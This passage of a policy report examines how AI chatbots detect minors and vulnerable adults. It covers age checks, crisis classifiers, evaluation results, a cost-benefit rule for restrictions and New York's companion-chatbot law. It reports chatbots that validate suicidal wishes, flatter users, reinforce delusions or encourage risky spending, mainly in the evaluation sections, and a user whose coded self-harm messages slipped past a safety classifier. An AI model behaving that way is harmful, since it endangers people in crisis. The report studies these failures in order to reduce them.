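Most of the algorithms pass more girls than boys as adults. Among seventeen-year-olds under Challenge-25, Yoti 003 passed 11% of girls born in East Africa and 1.2% of boys born there. For those born in Eastern Europe, the figures were 5% and 0.6%. Regula 000, one of the most accurate algorithms overall, passed 7% of the East African girls and 0.3% of the boys. A girl who is passed as an adult avoids an identity check but also loses the protections for her age.

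One exception to this pattern is an algorithm from Daon, which passed 9.4% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 6.7% of girls the same age. Hanaoka and colleagues also found that no algorithm was best for every group, so a service that picks its supplier by overall accuracy may get poor results for some users.

These figures compare people by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough substitute for ethnicity. NIST does not group people by skin tone, partly because it is technically difficult to determine from a photograph and partly because the software may respond to many other features, such as jaw shape. The East African group contains people born in Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. Many algorithms show a real gap between this group and Eastern Europeans, but nobody can tell from these results how much of it comes from skin tone.

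Newer algorithms estimate age more accurately. In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC reached an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and gaps between groups were both falling among the newest entries. The lowest Challenge-25 error in that update was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. NIST has also begun to report results for ages 13 to 16, which matter more to a chatbot company than to a shop selling alcohol.

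All these tests use stored photographs of people who had no reason to try to look older. They leave out disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool a camera, so more minors will probably get through in practice. Persona, the company that runs selfie checks for OpenAI, was not among the developers in the August 2025 results, and OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for the checks.

### Documents and age tokens

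Verification replaces the estimate with a record of the user's date of birth. In ChatGPT, the user opens a page run by Persona and, depending on the country, takes a live selfie, uploads a government ID, or does both. The ID must show the user's name, photograph and date of birth, but the user may cover the ID number. Persona reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photograph.

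Persona holds the images and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This keeps passport images out of OpenAI's systems, but the user has to trust a second company, and a leak of the images within those seven days could do more damage than a leaked date of birth.

Checking identity documents avoids the two-year errors of facial estimation, and matching the user's face to the document makes it harder to use somebody else's. Forgery is still possible, and a single check cannot show who uses the account later. A more common problem is probably that an adult has no suitable document or refuses to upload one. That adult stays in the teenage version even though the service has learned nothing new about their age.

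An age token could reduce the amount of information a user has to share. Figueira and colleagues describe a system in which the user proves their age once, on their own device, and the device then tells each service only an age range, such as under 13 or over 18. A phone's operating system or an app store could issue the token, so a chatbot company would not need to see the user's face, documents or date of birth. To give the chatbot a false age, a user would have to deceive the token's issuer.

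The token is only as accurate as the age check behind it. If the phone maker accepts a typed birthday, a child who types a false one will have the same false age in every app that relies on the token. Families also share devices, so when a nine-year-old uses her father's tablet, every service she opens receives his "over 18" token.

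## How does a service work out that an adult is vulnerable?

No document can prove most vulnerabilities other than age, and many of them come and go, so services have to use weaker evidence, such as what users say about themselves, signs of crisis in a conversation, changes over many conversations, spending, and reports from other people.

Adults also have little reason to mention a problem when they open an account, and the problem may start later. According to *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), many people who turn to chatbots for mental health support start with everyday tasks and disclose sensitive concerns only later. Others hide what they mean. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, who explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote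 only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger.

### What users disclose

An adult who tells an agent "My memory is getting worse, so check with my son before you pay anyone new" gives it better information than it could infer from months of messages. The request specifies which function to limit and shows that the user agrees to the limit. But people only disclose something like this if they trust the company with the information.

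*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Participants imagined chatbots with various privacy controls and rated how each control would affect their willingness to talk about anxiety, depression or a troubled relationship. Being able to delete what they had said raised their willingness most, ahead of processing data only on the user's device and keeping conversations out of AI training, which they found harder to understand. Many doubted that deletion would remove everything, including what the company had inferred from their chats.

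These answers suggest that users may mention depression less often to a service that keeps a permanent note of it. The products were imagined, though, so people may behave differently with real ones.

### From a message to an action

When a user doesn't ask for help directly, a service can use a crisis classifier, a program that checks conversations for signs of danger. Anthropic describes its own as a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai as they happen. It looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic says in its protocol on suicide risk that its systems also try to recognise users who want advice on helping somebody else.

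When the classifier flags a conversation, Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines for the user's region. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and neither using nor ignoring it affects the account. A system separate from Claude produces the banner. Anthropic also trains Claude itself to respond with care and suggest human support.

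A flag therefore shows only that the conversation touches on suicide or self-harm. A novelist may get the same banner as someone in danger. Anthropic accepts this because it would rather offer unneeded help than miss a person who needs it, and the banner takes only a couple of seconds of the novelist's time. The same flag would be a poor reason to block a bank transfer, because a mistake there would do more harm.

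OpenAI goes further for adults who have named a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
3. Trained people review the situation, as they do before OpenAI alerts a parent.
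4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message, again without chat details, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

The human review makes sense because a mistaken alert does much more damage than a mistaken banner. The alert could reveal a private struggle to a friend whom the user named as a contact a year earlier and has since fallen out with. The user can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis.

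Neither company's account of its crisis system mentions turning off an agent's functions. A man in a manic episode may therefore see a helpline banner while his agent keeps shopping for him.

### How often crisis classifiers are wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic give no error rates for detection in these accounts. More detailed figures come from companies that specialise in health.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system from Sword Health, the company where most of them work. A fast classifier reads each new message and the conversation before it, then labels the message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower reasoning model checks each flagged message to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If the danger still looks real, the system gives the chatbot instructions based on clinical guidelines,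 such as what to ask and which crisis services to offer.

Psychologists labelled simulated conversations between this system and an AI model playing a patient. The system flagged 92% of the conversations they considered risky and 15% of those they considered safe. It also raised the estimated chance that the chatbot's next response would be suitable, from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model.

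But the system was often late. It first flagged the danger at the same message as the psychologists in 55% of risky conversations, and two or more messages later in 21%. A short delay may not matter much when the response is a helpline number, but an agent could complete a purchase in that time. When more than one psychologist judged a conversation risky, they chose the same starting message only 61% of the time, so no classifier could have matched them all.

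About two-thirds of the conversations in this test were risky, far more than a real service would see. If 1% were risky, the same error rates would produce about 16 false alarms for every real case.

Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, studied 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A second AI model reread every conversation. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of the conversations that this model flagged. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed about 15% of the real cases that the second model flagged.

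Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations its classifier missed, which is good evidence for using two separate layers. In a random sample of 600 conversations, the second model found all six real cases but wrongly flagged five others.

### How many users show signs of crisis

The most widely quoted estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column is each share multiplied by 800 million weekly users, a round number based on the "over 800 million" that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives for ChatGPT.

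| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimates also cover only what people type, so they leave out a user who is planning suicide but never mentions it to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement could alter the figures a lot, and that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. Its May 2026 posts on Trusted Contact and on its use of context call such cases rare or uncommon but give no new percentages.

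Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a broader measure. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with an automated tool and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. This is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's share of users. They also found that users rated conversations more favourably when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. A company that waits for complaints would therefore miss many of these cases.

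### Recognising a suicide plan

Clinicians treat the move from suicidal thoughts to a plan as a turning point that calls for a different response. MIRROR-Eval, a test from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measures whether chatbots recognise this change. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play six people, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68. The model played each person in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a plan. The team ran 960 20-turn conversations on the public versions of two companion products, Replika and Character.AI, and four general assistants.

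GPT-5.4 then graded every reply. A chatbot counted as fully recognising the risk in a conversation if its replies matched the seriousness of at least 60% of the messages that showed risk and it missed no message about a plan or an attempt. GPT-5.4 also counted harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the user is a burden or taking the place of professional care.

| Product | Full recognition, thoughts | Full recognition, plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
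|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 62–88% | 17–28% | 85–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |

Character.AI's characters recognised the danger least often when it was greatest. Part of this drop in recognition comes from the scoring. A chatbot that misses even one message about a plan can't be scored as fully recognising the danger, and conversations about plans contain more of these messages. That may also help explain why Claude's recognition fell even though it had the lowest rate of repeated harm.

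Recognising the risk did little by itself to make a chatbot safe. Grok recognised it in 85% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully at least five times in 83% of them. In one conversation, it told the simulated widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad". Companion apps offered a crisis referral in only 18% of conversations about a plan, compared with 97% for the general assistants. A better classifier would therefore be of limited use to a companion app unless the company also changed how the character responds once a risk is flagged.

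The users were simulated, and a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's own model. But the gap between companion apps and the safest assistants is probably too large for judge bias to explain.

### Patterns over many messages and conversations

Danger is harder to recognise when it builds up slowly. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, describes how a model can start well but then fail to return to an ambiguous remark, or continue with earlier advice after the user's circumstances have changed.

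Repeated flags are better evidence of vulnerability than a single flag. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analysed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that risk factors tended to recur in the next reply and to appear together. It treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests turning months of conversation into a series of measurements and looking for the point when a person's behaviour starts to change quickly. This is a research proposal, and a company would have to store a lot of intimate material to try it.

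OpenAI uses a more limited form of memory. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of danger. If a user describes suicidal thoughts on Tuesday and asks a seemingly harmless question about medication on Thursday, the note lets ChatGPT connect the two. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about self-harm or harm to others.

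In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so we don't know how often responses are still unsafe. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a false note would affect later conversations, and the user might never find out why ChatGPT had become more cautious.

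### Spending and account data

Neither Anthropic's crisis detection nor OpenAI's safety summaries would show that a user's spending had tripled. Banks and agents with access to payments could detect the increase, but it can have many causes.

Missed bills are one possible sign of dementia. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, compared the credit records of about 81,000 older Americans who lived alone. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who developed dementia were behind on a bill, compared with 7.3% of similar people who did not develop it. The difference is useful to researchers, but it is too small for a service to reasonably restrict a customer because of missed bills alone.

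Exploitation may leave clearer traces, such as a first payment to a stranger followed by several larger ones. But a widower who sends £5,000 to a new account may be paying a fraudster, a builder or his granddaughter. Error rates are also hard to measure, because a victim who trusts the fraudster will tell the bank the payment is genuine, and the bank may then record its correct warning as a false positive.

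An agent could sometimes do better than a bank because it may also see the email in which a fraudster told the widower to pay within the hour and tell nobody. But it would have to read his private messages for signs of fraud. A less intrusive precaution is to delay any unusually large first payment to a new account, which the agent can do without deciding whether he is vulnerable.

### Reports from carers and clinicians

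Relatives who visit regularly may notice unopened post and spoiled food long before the person's messages to a chatbot change. Clinicians can add a diagnosis and an opinion on what the person can still manage, but confidentiality usually limits what they can tell a company without the patient's consent.

Anthropic's protocol allows for reports from users and referrals from third parties. Anthropic's staff assess how specific and imminent a suicide risk is and decide on a response. The protocol does not list the possible responses or explain how Anthropic checks who is reporting. These omissions would matter more if a report could limit an agent's access to money, because a relative may have a motive to make a false report. A service could reduce the danger of false reports by telling the user about each one and making any restriction expire unless someone renews it.

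### Protection without a diagnosis

Some researchers want services to adapt to vulnerable users without deciding which users those are. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) make such a proposal in *Beyond Her*, based on a study of role-play companions. They recruited 102 adults in Australia, who chatted with AI characters for a week and then stopped for a week. They used questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety to place 57 participants in a healthy group and 45 in three vulnerable groups.

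About 24% of the healthy group's exchanges contained flagged material, mainly violence and harassment, compared with 6% to 12% in the vulnerable groups. Much of this may have been play, such as a sword fight with an anime villain. A service that restricted the users with the most flags would therefore have restricted many healthy users.

In the mildly distressed group, depression scores fell during the week of chatting and rose again afterwards. This would matter because nobody watching the conversations could have seen it. But the group had only ten members, and the reported test statistic looks too small for the significance level the paper gives, so the result is weak evidence.

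Deng and colleagues argue that platforms should not verify vulnerability as they verify age, or keep lasting psychological profiles. Instead, a platform could ask new users to choose their reason for coming from a list. Someone who picks loneliness might see more characters who act as mentors or supportive friends, and fewer of the romantic characters that the study links to worse moods in its most distressed group. The platform could also respond to signs that an interaction is becoming risky. It could do both without labelling the user as depressed.

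This works well when the response is mild. If the platform guesses wrong, the user sees a different set of characters and can still search for the others. Withholding a payment function on such weak evidence would be harder to justify.

In the same paper, Deng and colleagues also want platforms to track how long flagged episodes last and whether they recur, so that the platforms can offer support during or after use. They do not say how long a platform should keep this information, and a year of it would effectively be a psychological profile of the user.

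There is still a good argument for keeping some records. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, for privacy reasons, and with that method a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months may look like several people having ordinary chats. Dementia is even harder to spot, because the service has to compare the user with how they were a year or two earlier. But old records can mislead. *Remembering Is Not Enough*, which simulates crises using the real chat histories of 22 consenting users, examines whether a chatbot's support keeps up with a person's recovery. A restriction based on a record of a crisis can likewise stay in place after the person has recovered.

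How long a service keeps a record should therefore depend on the danger. OpenAI's temporary notes suit a crisis that may pass within days. To detect slow decline, a bank could ask customers, while they are well, to let its agent compare their spending with previous years and alert a named relative to a marked change. The bank already holds the transactions, so it would not need to record anyone's mood, but British data protection law sets conditions on recording a suspected health problem. Like other opt-in protections, this would miss some people, probably including many who live alone and have nobody to name.

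## When is it better to restrict one group than everyone?

Restricting one group is better when most of the danger falls on people the service can identify reasonably well, and when the limit would take away something everyone else values. Every method of finding vulnerable users misses some of them and restricts some other people by mistake. A service could avoid having to identify them by putting the same limit on everyone, but it would then restrict all its users to protect the few who need it.

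### Evidence that risk depends on the user

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine chatbots treat vulnerable and healthy users. An AI model played people with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. Each simulated person wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as reassurance, agreement with a distorted belief, or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting kinds of user talked to every chatbot three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another AI model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

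The team repeated the test with a simulated mentally healthy adult who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots behaved significantly better. Among the vulnerable users, scores were worst for psychosis and mania and best for OCD. These scores also rose as the conversations went on.

Risk was highest when normally supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem. Praise for a bold plan may help a shy person apply for a better job, but it may encourage someone in a manic episode to spend their savings. Risk also depended on the request. Users with OCD generally received fairly safe replies, except when they tried to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky, so restricting everyone with OCD would affect many conversations that go well.

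The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often real conversations go wrong. The scoring is also rough, since two doctors' ratings of the same exchanges correlated at only 0.41. The AI judge's ratings correlated slightly better with those of individual doctors, at 0.49. The judge rated the chatbots' replies, so its scores don't measure harm to people.

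One result supports improving how a chatbot responds to everyone rather than restricting one group. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, averaged 1.02 with the vulnerable users, almost the lowest possible score (lower is better). GPT-5 was next at 3.02. If a chatbot already responds well to people with psychosis, there is less need to identify them, and healthy users lose nothing when it declines to encourage delusions. But these scores measure conversation, so they don't show whether an agent should have access to a manic user's payment card.

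A reply can also be sensible in general but bad advice for the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once knowing nothing about the user and once with a profile of them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which ranged from low to high vulnerability.

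Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for users with high vulnerability. Withholding these answers from everyone would take good advice away from people who could use it safely.

In a second experiment, including the user's circumstances in the question reduced this problem only a little. When the researchers added up to five facts about the user, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. A poor choice of facts doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the details ordinary users said they would mention largely matched the ones professionals considered important.

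Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. A judge that has just read about someone's debts and isolation may score an answer too low, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap is more convincing because it was the same for all three chatbots and both subjects.

General safety tests overlook some dangers to older people. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 types of risk specific to this group, covering mental well-being, money, medicine, manipulation and prejudice, and privacy. The researchers drew on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum about eldercare, 25 reported incidents involving AI and six earlier studies. In one example, a user asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. The instructions may be harmless for most people, but an older person who has trouble moving could have a serious fall. The researchers kept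 only risks they judged to affect older people disproportionately, so the list doesn't measure how much more often older people are harmed.

The team then tested ten models on 500 questions of this kind. A reply counted as safe only if it both acknowledged the age-related danger and avoided helping with it. Under this strict standard, seven of the models gave unsafe replies more than half the time. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 44% of the questions but failed both requirements in only 14%.

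Many of the models could recognise the danger but didn't act on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 95% of the questions as unsafe when asked to judge them, but answered only 45% safely. The researchers added a program that looked for these risks and gave the model guidance before it answered, which raised GPT-5.1's share of safe replies from 56% to 92%. Older users still got an answer, so they lost much less than if the model had refused. Fan and colleagues also warn against assuming that older people are incapable, and want services to treat age as one cue among several.

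### The decision rule

Suppose that a restriction brings a vulnerable user a net gain of *g*, after subtracting anything that user loses from it, and costs any other user *b*. If a particular person has a probability *p* of being vulnerable, restricting them has an expected benefit of *p* × *g* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *b*. The benefit is larger than the cost when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *g*).

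For example, an agent could delay large payments to new recipients. If the delay is worth 10 units to a vulnerable user and inconveniences anyone else by 1 unit, the threshold is a 1/11 (9.1%) chance that the user is vulnerable. The agent should delay the payment for a user with a 15% chance of being vulnerable, but not for one with a 5% chance.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *g* to *b*, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If *g* is 100 times *b*, the threshold falls to about 1%. A service can therefore be right to restrict someone who is probably not vulnerable, provided that a mistaken restriction would do that person little harm compared with the gain from a correct one.

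A universal restriction treats every user as having the base-rate probability of being vulnerable. It is better than doing nothing only if the base rate is above the threshold.

### When the group is rare

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of a service's million users were vulnerable, that would be 1,500 people. A classifier that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 vulnerable users and 9,985 others, so 11.9% of the users it flagged would be vulnerable.

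With *g* = 10 and *b* = 1, restricting the flagged users gains 13,500 units and loses 9,985, for a net gain of 3,515. Restricting everyone gains 15,000 and loses 998,500, for a net loss of 983,500. It protects the 150 vulnerable people the classifier missed, but it also restricts another 988,515 people who don't need it.

Targeting is much better than restricting everyone here, but only slightly better than restricting no one. If *g* is 5 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 16.7%, above the classifier's precision, and targeting has a net loss of 3,235. It breaks even when *g* is about 7.4.

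A service can't assume that its restriction achieves the full gain, since a safeguard that works only half the time achieves half the gain on average. Fowler reported in October 2026 that testers with teenage accounts had discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without ChatGPT alerting the linked parent.

### When the group is common

Minors are a better target for restriction because there are many more of them. If 10% of the million users are minors, and the system misses 12% of them (the rate The Decoder gave for OpenAI's system) and wrongly flags 5% of adults, it restricts 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults. About two-thirds of the restricted users are then minors.

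With *g* = 10 and *b* = 1 again, targeting has a net gain of 835,000. The universal restriction has a net gain of 100,000, because the base rate of 10% is slightly above the threshold of 9.1%. If only 8% of users were minors, the universal restriction would have a net loss of 120,000.

Restricting one group is better than restricting everyone unless even the users whom the system clears are likely enough to be vulnerable. In this example, the system clears 867,000 people, of whom 12,000, or 1.4%, are minors. That share is far below the threshold, so the service should not restrict the people it clears.

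The answer would change for an app used mainly by schoolchildren. If 60% of its users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, nearly 16% of the users the system cleared would be minors. The app should then restrict everyone, perhaps with a way for adults to prove their age.

### Choosing the threshold

Precision is an average, so it can hide a group of users whom the service should not have flagged. Suppose the 11,335 people flagged in the rare case fall into two groups. The classifier gives high scores to 2,335 of them, of whom 1,000 are vulnerable, and lower scores to the other 9,000, of whom 350 are vulnerable.

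Only 3.9% of the lower-scoring group are vulnerable, below the 9.1% threshold. Restricting only the high-scoring group raises the service's net gain from 3,515 to 8,665, but the service then misses 500 of the 1,500 vulnerable users instead of 150. If one of those 500 comes to harm, the choice will be hard to defend, even if it produced the higher net gain.

OpenAI leans the other way for teenagers. It said in September 2025 that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict, and it applies the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. Under the rule, this means treating *g* as large compared with *b* and choosing a low threshold. Neither its January 2026 announcement nor its help page gives the probability at which OpenAI moves an account to the teenage version, so outsiders can't tell how heavily it weighs adults' losses.

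A company's own interests might also lead it to set a lower threshold for restricting users than the users' interests would justify. It may be sued if it fails to identify a teenager, but may lose only a subscription if it wrongly restricts an adult.

A service can set a different threshold for each function. Suppose an account has a 10% chance of belonging to a minor, and each restriction would bring a gain of 10 if it does. If limiting violent roleplay means a loss of 0.2 to an adult, the threshold is 2%, so the service should apply the limit. Shutting the user out entirely might mean a loss of 5 to an adult, which raises the threshold to 33%, and a 10% chance is too low to justify it. Deciding separately for each function would spare many adults the full teenage version.

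### Light safeguards

Some protections inconvenience other users so little that a service can give them to everyone. Suppose that, in the rare case, a brief warning before the first large payment to a new recipient brings each vulnerable user a gain of 5 and every other user a loss of 0.005. Across a million users, the gains total 7,500 and the losses total 4,992.5, for a net gain of about 2,508.

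The table compares this warning with the strict restriction from the rare case, for which *g* = 10 and *b* = 1.

| Measure | Flagged users only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Strict restriction | +3,515 | −983,500 |
| Light safeguard | +6,700 | +2,508 |

On these assumptions, the best option is to show the warning only to flagged users, as Anthropic does with its helpline banner. But if the classifier detected fewer than about 34% of the vulnerable users, showing the warning to everyone would be better. A warning for everyone also reaches the people the classifier misses, and the service doesn't have to examine anyone's conversations or label anyone as vulnerable.

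Small harms add up across a million people. If the warning harmed each of the other users by 0.008 instead of 0.005, showing it to everyone would do a net harm of 488. Repetition could easily increase the harm that much. People who see a warning before every payment will probably start approving without reading, so the warning will annoy them more and protect them less.

A service that already has a light safeguard should judge a strict one by how much it adds. Suppose everyone sees the warning and the service also restricts flagged users, raising the total gain from 5 to 10 for those who are vulnerable. Together, the two measures produce a net loss of about 678, so the warning alone would be better.

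### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation omits displacement, in which restricted users move to another service or method instead of stopping. A man whose agent won't arrange a loan may apply on the lender's website. In the rare case, targeting would no longer be worthwhile if more than about 26% of the restricted vulnerable users found an equally dangerous alternative.

Targeting can also cause stigma, whereas a universal restriction singles nobody out. A woman who learns that her bank's agent has classed her as mentally ill may feel humiliated, whether or not the classification is right, and may stop telling it anything personal.

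Even users who are never restricted lose privacy, because the service has to analyse everyone to find the few it is looking for. If this analysis harmed each of the million users by just 0.004 units, the total harm would exceed the net gain of 3,515. Age prediction for minors would remain beneficial even with much greater harm to privacy, because its net gain is 835,000.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. An average false positive rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for most people and 5% for night-shift workers or people writing in a second language. TechRadar suggests that late-night use may contribute to ChatGPT giving adults its teenage version. A nurse who works nights could then be misclassified each time the system updated its prediction.

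### Correcting mistakes

A wrong restriction does less harm if it ends quickly. Suppose an appeals process in the rare case halves the average harm to wrongly restricted users, from 1 to 0.5. The net gain from targeting rises from 3,515 to about 8,508, and the loss at *g* = 5 becomes a gain of about 1,758. The threshold also falls from 9.1% to 4.8%, so a service that corrects its mistakes quickly can act on weaker evidence.

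These figures depend on appeals lifting the restriction only for people who are not vulnerable. Someone in a manic episode may be the most eager to appeal, so a payment limit they can remove with one tap would do little to protect them.

Users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. OpenAI sends an email and a prompt when it moves an adult's account to another age category, and many users can also check their category in the settings. For a suspected mental health crisis, a notice should probably describe the limit and leave out the diagnosis. "Payments over £500 will wait until tomorrow" gives the user enough information to object, without telling them that software has flagged them as possibly manic.

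**Appeal.** Many adults objected to the proof of age OpenAI wanted as well as to being mistaken for minors. In complaints TechRadar collected in January 2026, one user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Another understood the purpose but wanted "a less invasive way". Two months earlier, PiunikaWeb (2025) had reported similar complaints from paying subscribers, including one who asked why their credit card payments didn't prove their age. A card should count as some evidence of age, though a parent may be paying for a teenager's account. These complaints show what went wrong for some adults, but not how often it happens.

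A selfie is also least useful to the adults most likely to be mistaken for minors. A nineteen-year-old may well behave like a seventeen-year-old online and look like one on camera, so the appeal can misclassify them as a minor again unless they upload an identity document.

Not all users have the same access to an appeal. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would always have a "fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its current help page, adults whom an updated prediction moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, but others should check whether the option is available to them. Because of a temporary fault, the mobile apps have also shown the option to people who can't use it.

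A human reviewer can consider evidence that the automatic process ignores. PiunikaWeb reports that OpenAI corrected one subscriber's age by hand, without asking for identification, after the subscriber emailed to say that their Google account was more than 18 years old. This was sensible, because the owner of an account that old is almost certainly an adult.

The classifier in the rare case flags 11,335 people per million users. Having a person review each case for five minutes would take about 945 hours, or more than 750,000 hours for a service with 800 million users. A service could reasonably apply a mild limit automatically and have staff review it only if the user appeals. But a person should review the case before the service contacts a relative or blocks access to money.

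OpenAI can schedule the removal of teenage protections because it's known in advance when a user will turn 18. It sends a notice about a week earlier, which gives the family a chance to spot a mistake. But if a fifteen-year-old is wrongly classified as about to turn 18, the parent can't correct the error. According to OpenAI, only the teenager can complete the age check, so the parent has to ask them to do it. A teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to refuse. OpenAI could let a linked parent pause the change while it investigates. A user who really is turning 18 would wait only a few days longer.

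The service can't know when a crisis will end, so it has to choose when the restriction will. For a suspected manic episode, an agent might hold large payments for a day, and stop doing so after two weeks unless new signs appeared. Some people would still be unwell by then, but without an end date, people who had recovered would have to prove they were well to have the restriction lifted.

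## Which laws require chatbots and agents to treat some users differently?

OpenAI and its competitors have mostly decided for themselves how sure they must be of a user's age before restricting that user. A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 will set a standard for users in the state from 1 January 2027. It requires a chatbot company to withhold twelve features from every user unless it has determined that the user is not a minor. California requires less of companies, China adds duties towards older people, and the European Union forbids exploiting vulnerable people but doesn't require anyone to exclude them.

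### New York's twelve barred features

The New York law on "AI companions" covers much more than companion apps. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude seem to fit this definition, as does Character.AI.

With a restricted user, the chatbot may not:

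1. suggest that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. present anything as its own opinion or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user
5. ask about or discuss the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
6. use health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
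7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general bans by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage the user to keep secrets about the chatbot, withdraw from people or avoid help
11. put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails
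12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The bans cover behaviour that few people would defend, such as telling a child to hide an eating disorder, but some could also affect ordinary homework help. "I think your second draft is stronger" might count as an opinion, and a chatbot that acts as a maths tutor might be implying a professional relationship. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told ABC News that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

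The sixth ban limits the memory that helps a chatbot build attachment, but it has no exception for safety. ChatGPT would therefore appear to break the law if it used OpenAI's safety summaries to recall suicidal thoughts that a sixteen-year-old in New York had mentioned in an earlier conversation. The attorney general should clarify whether this is allowed before the law takes effect.

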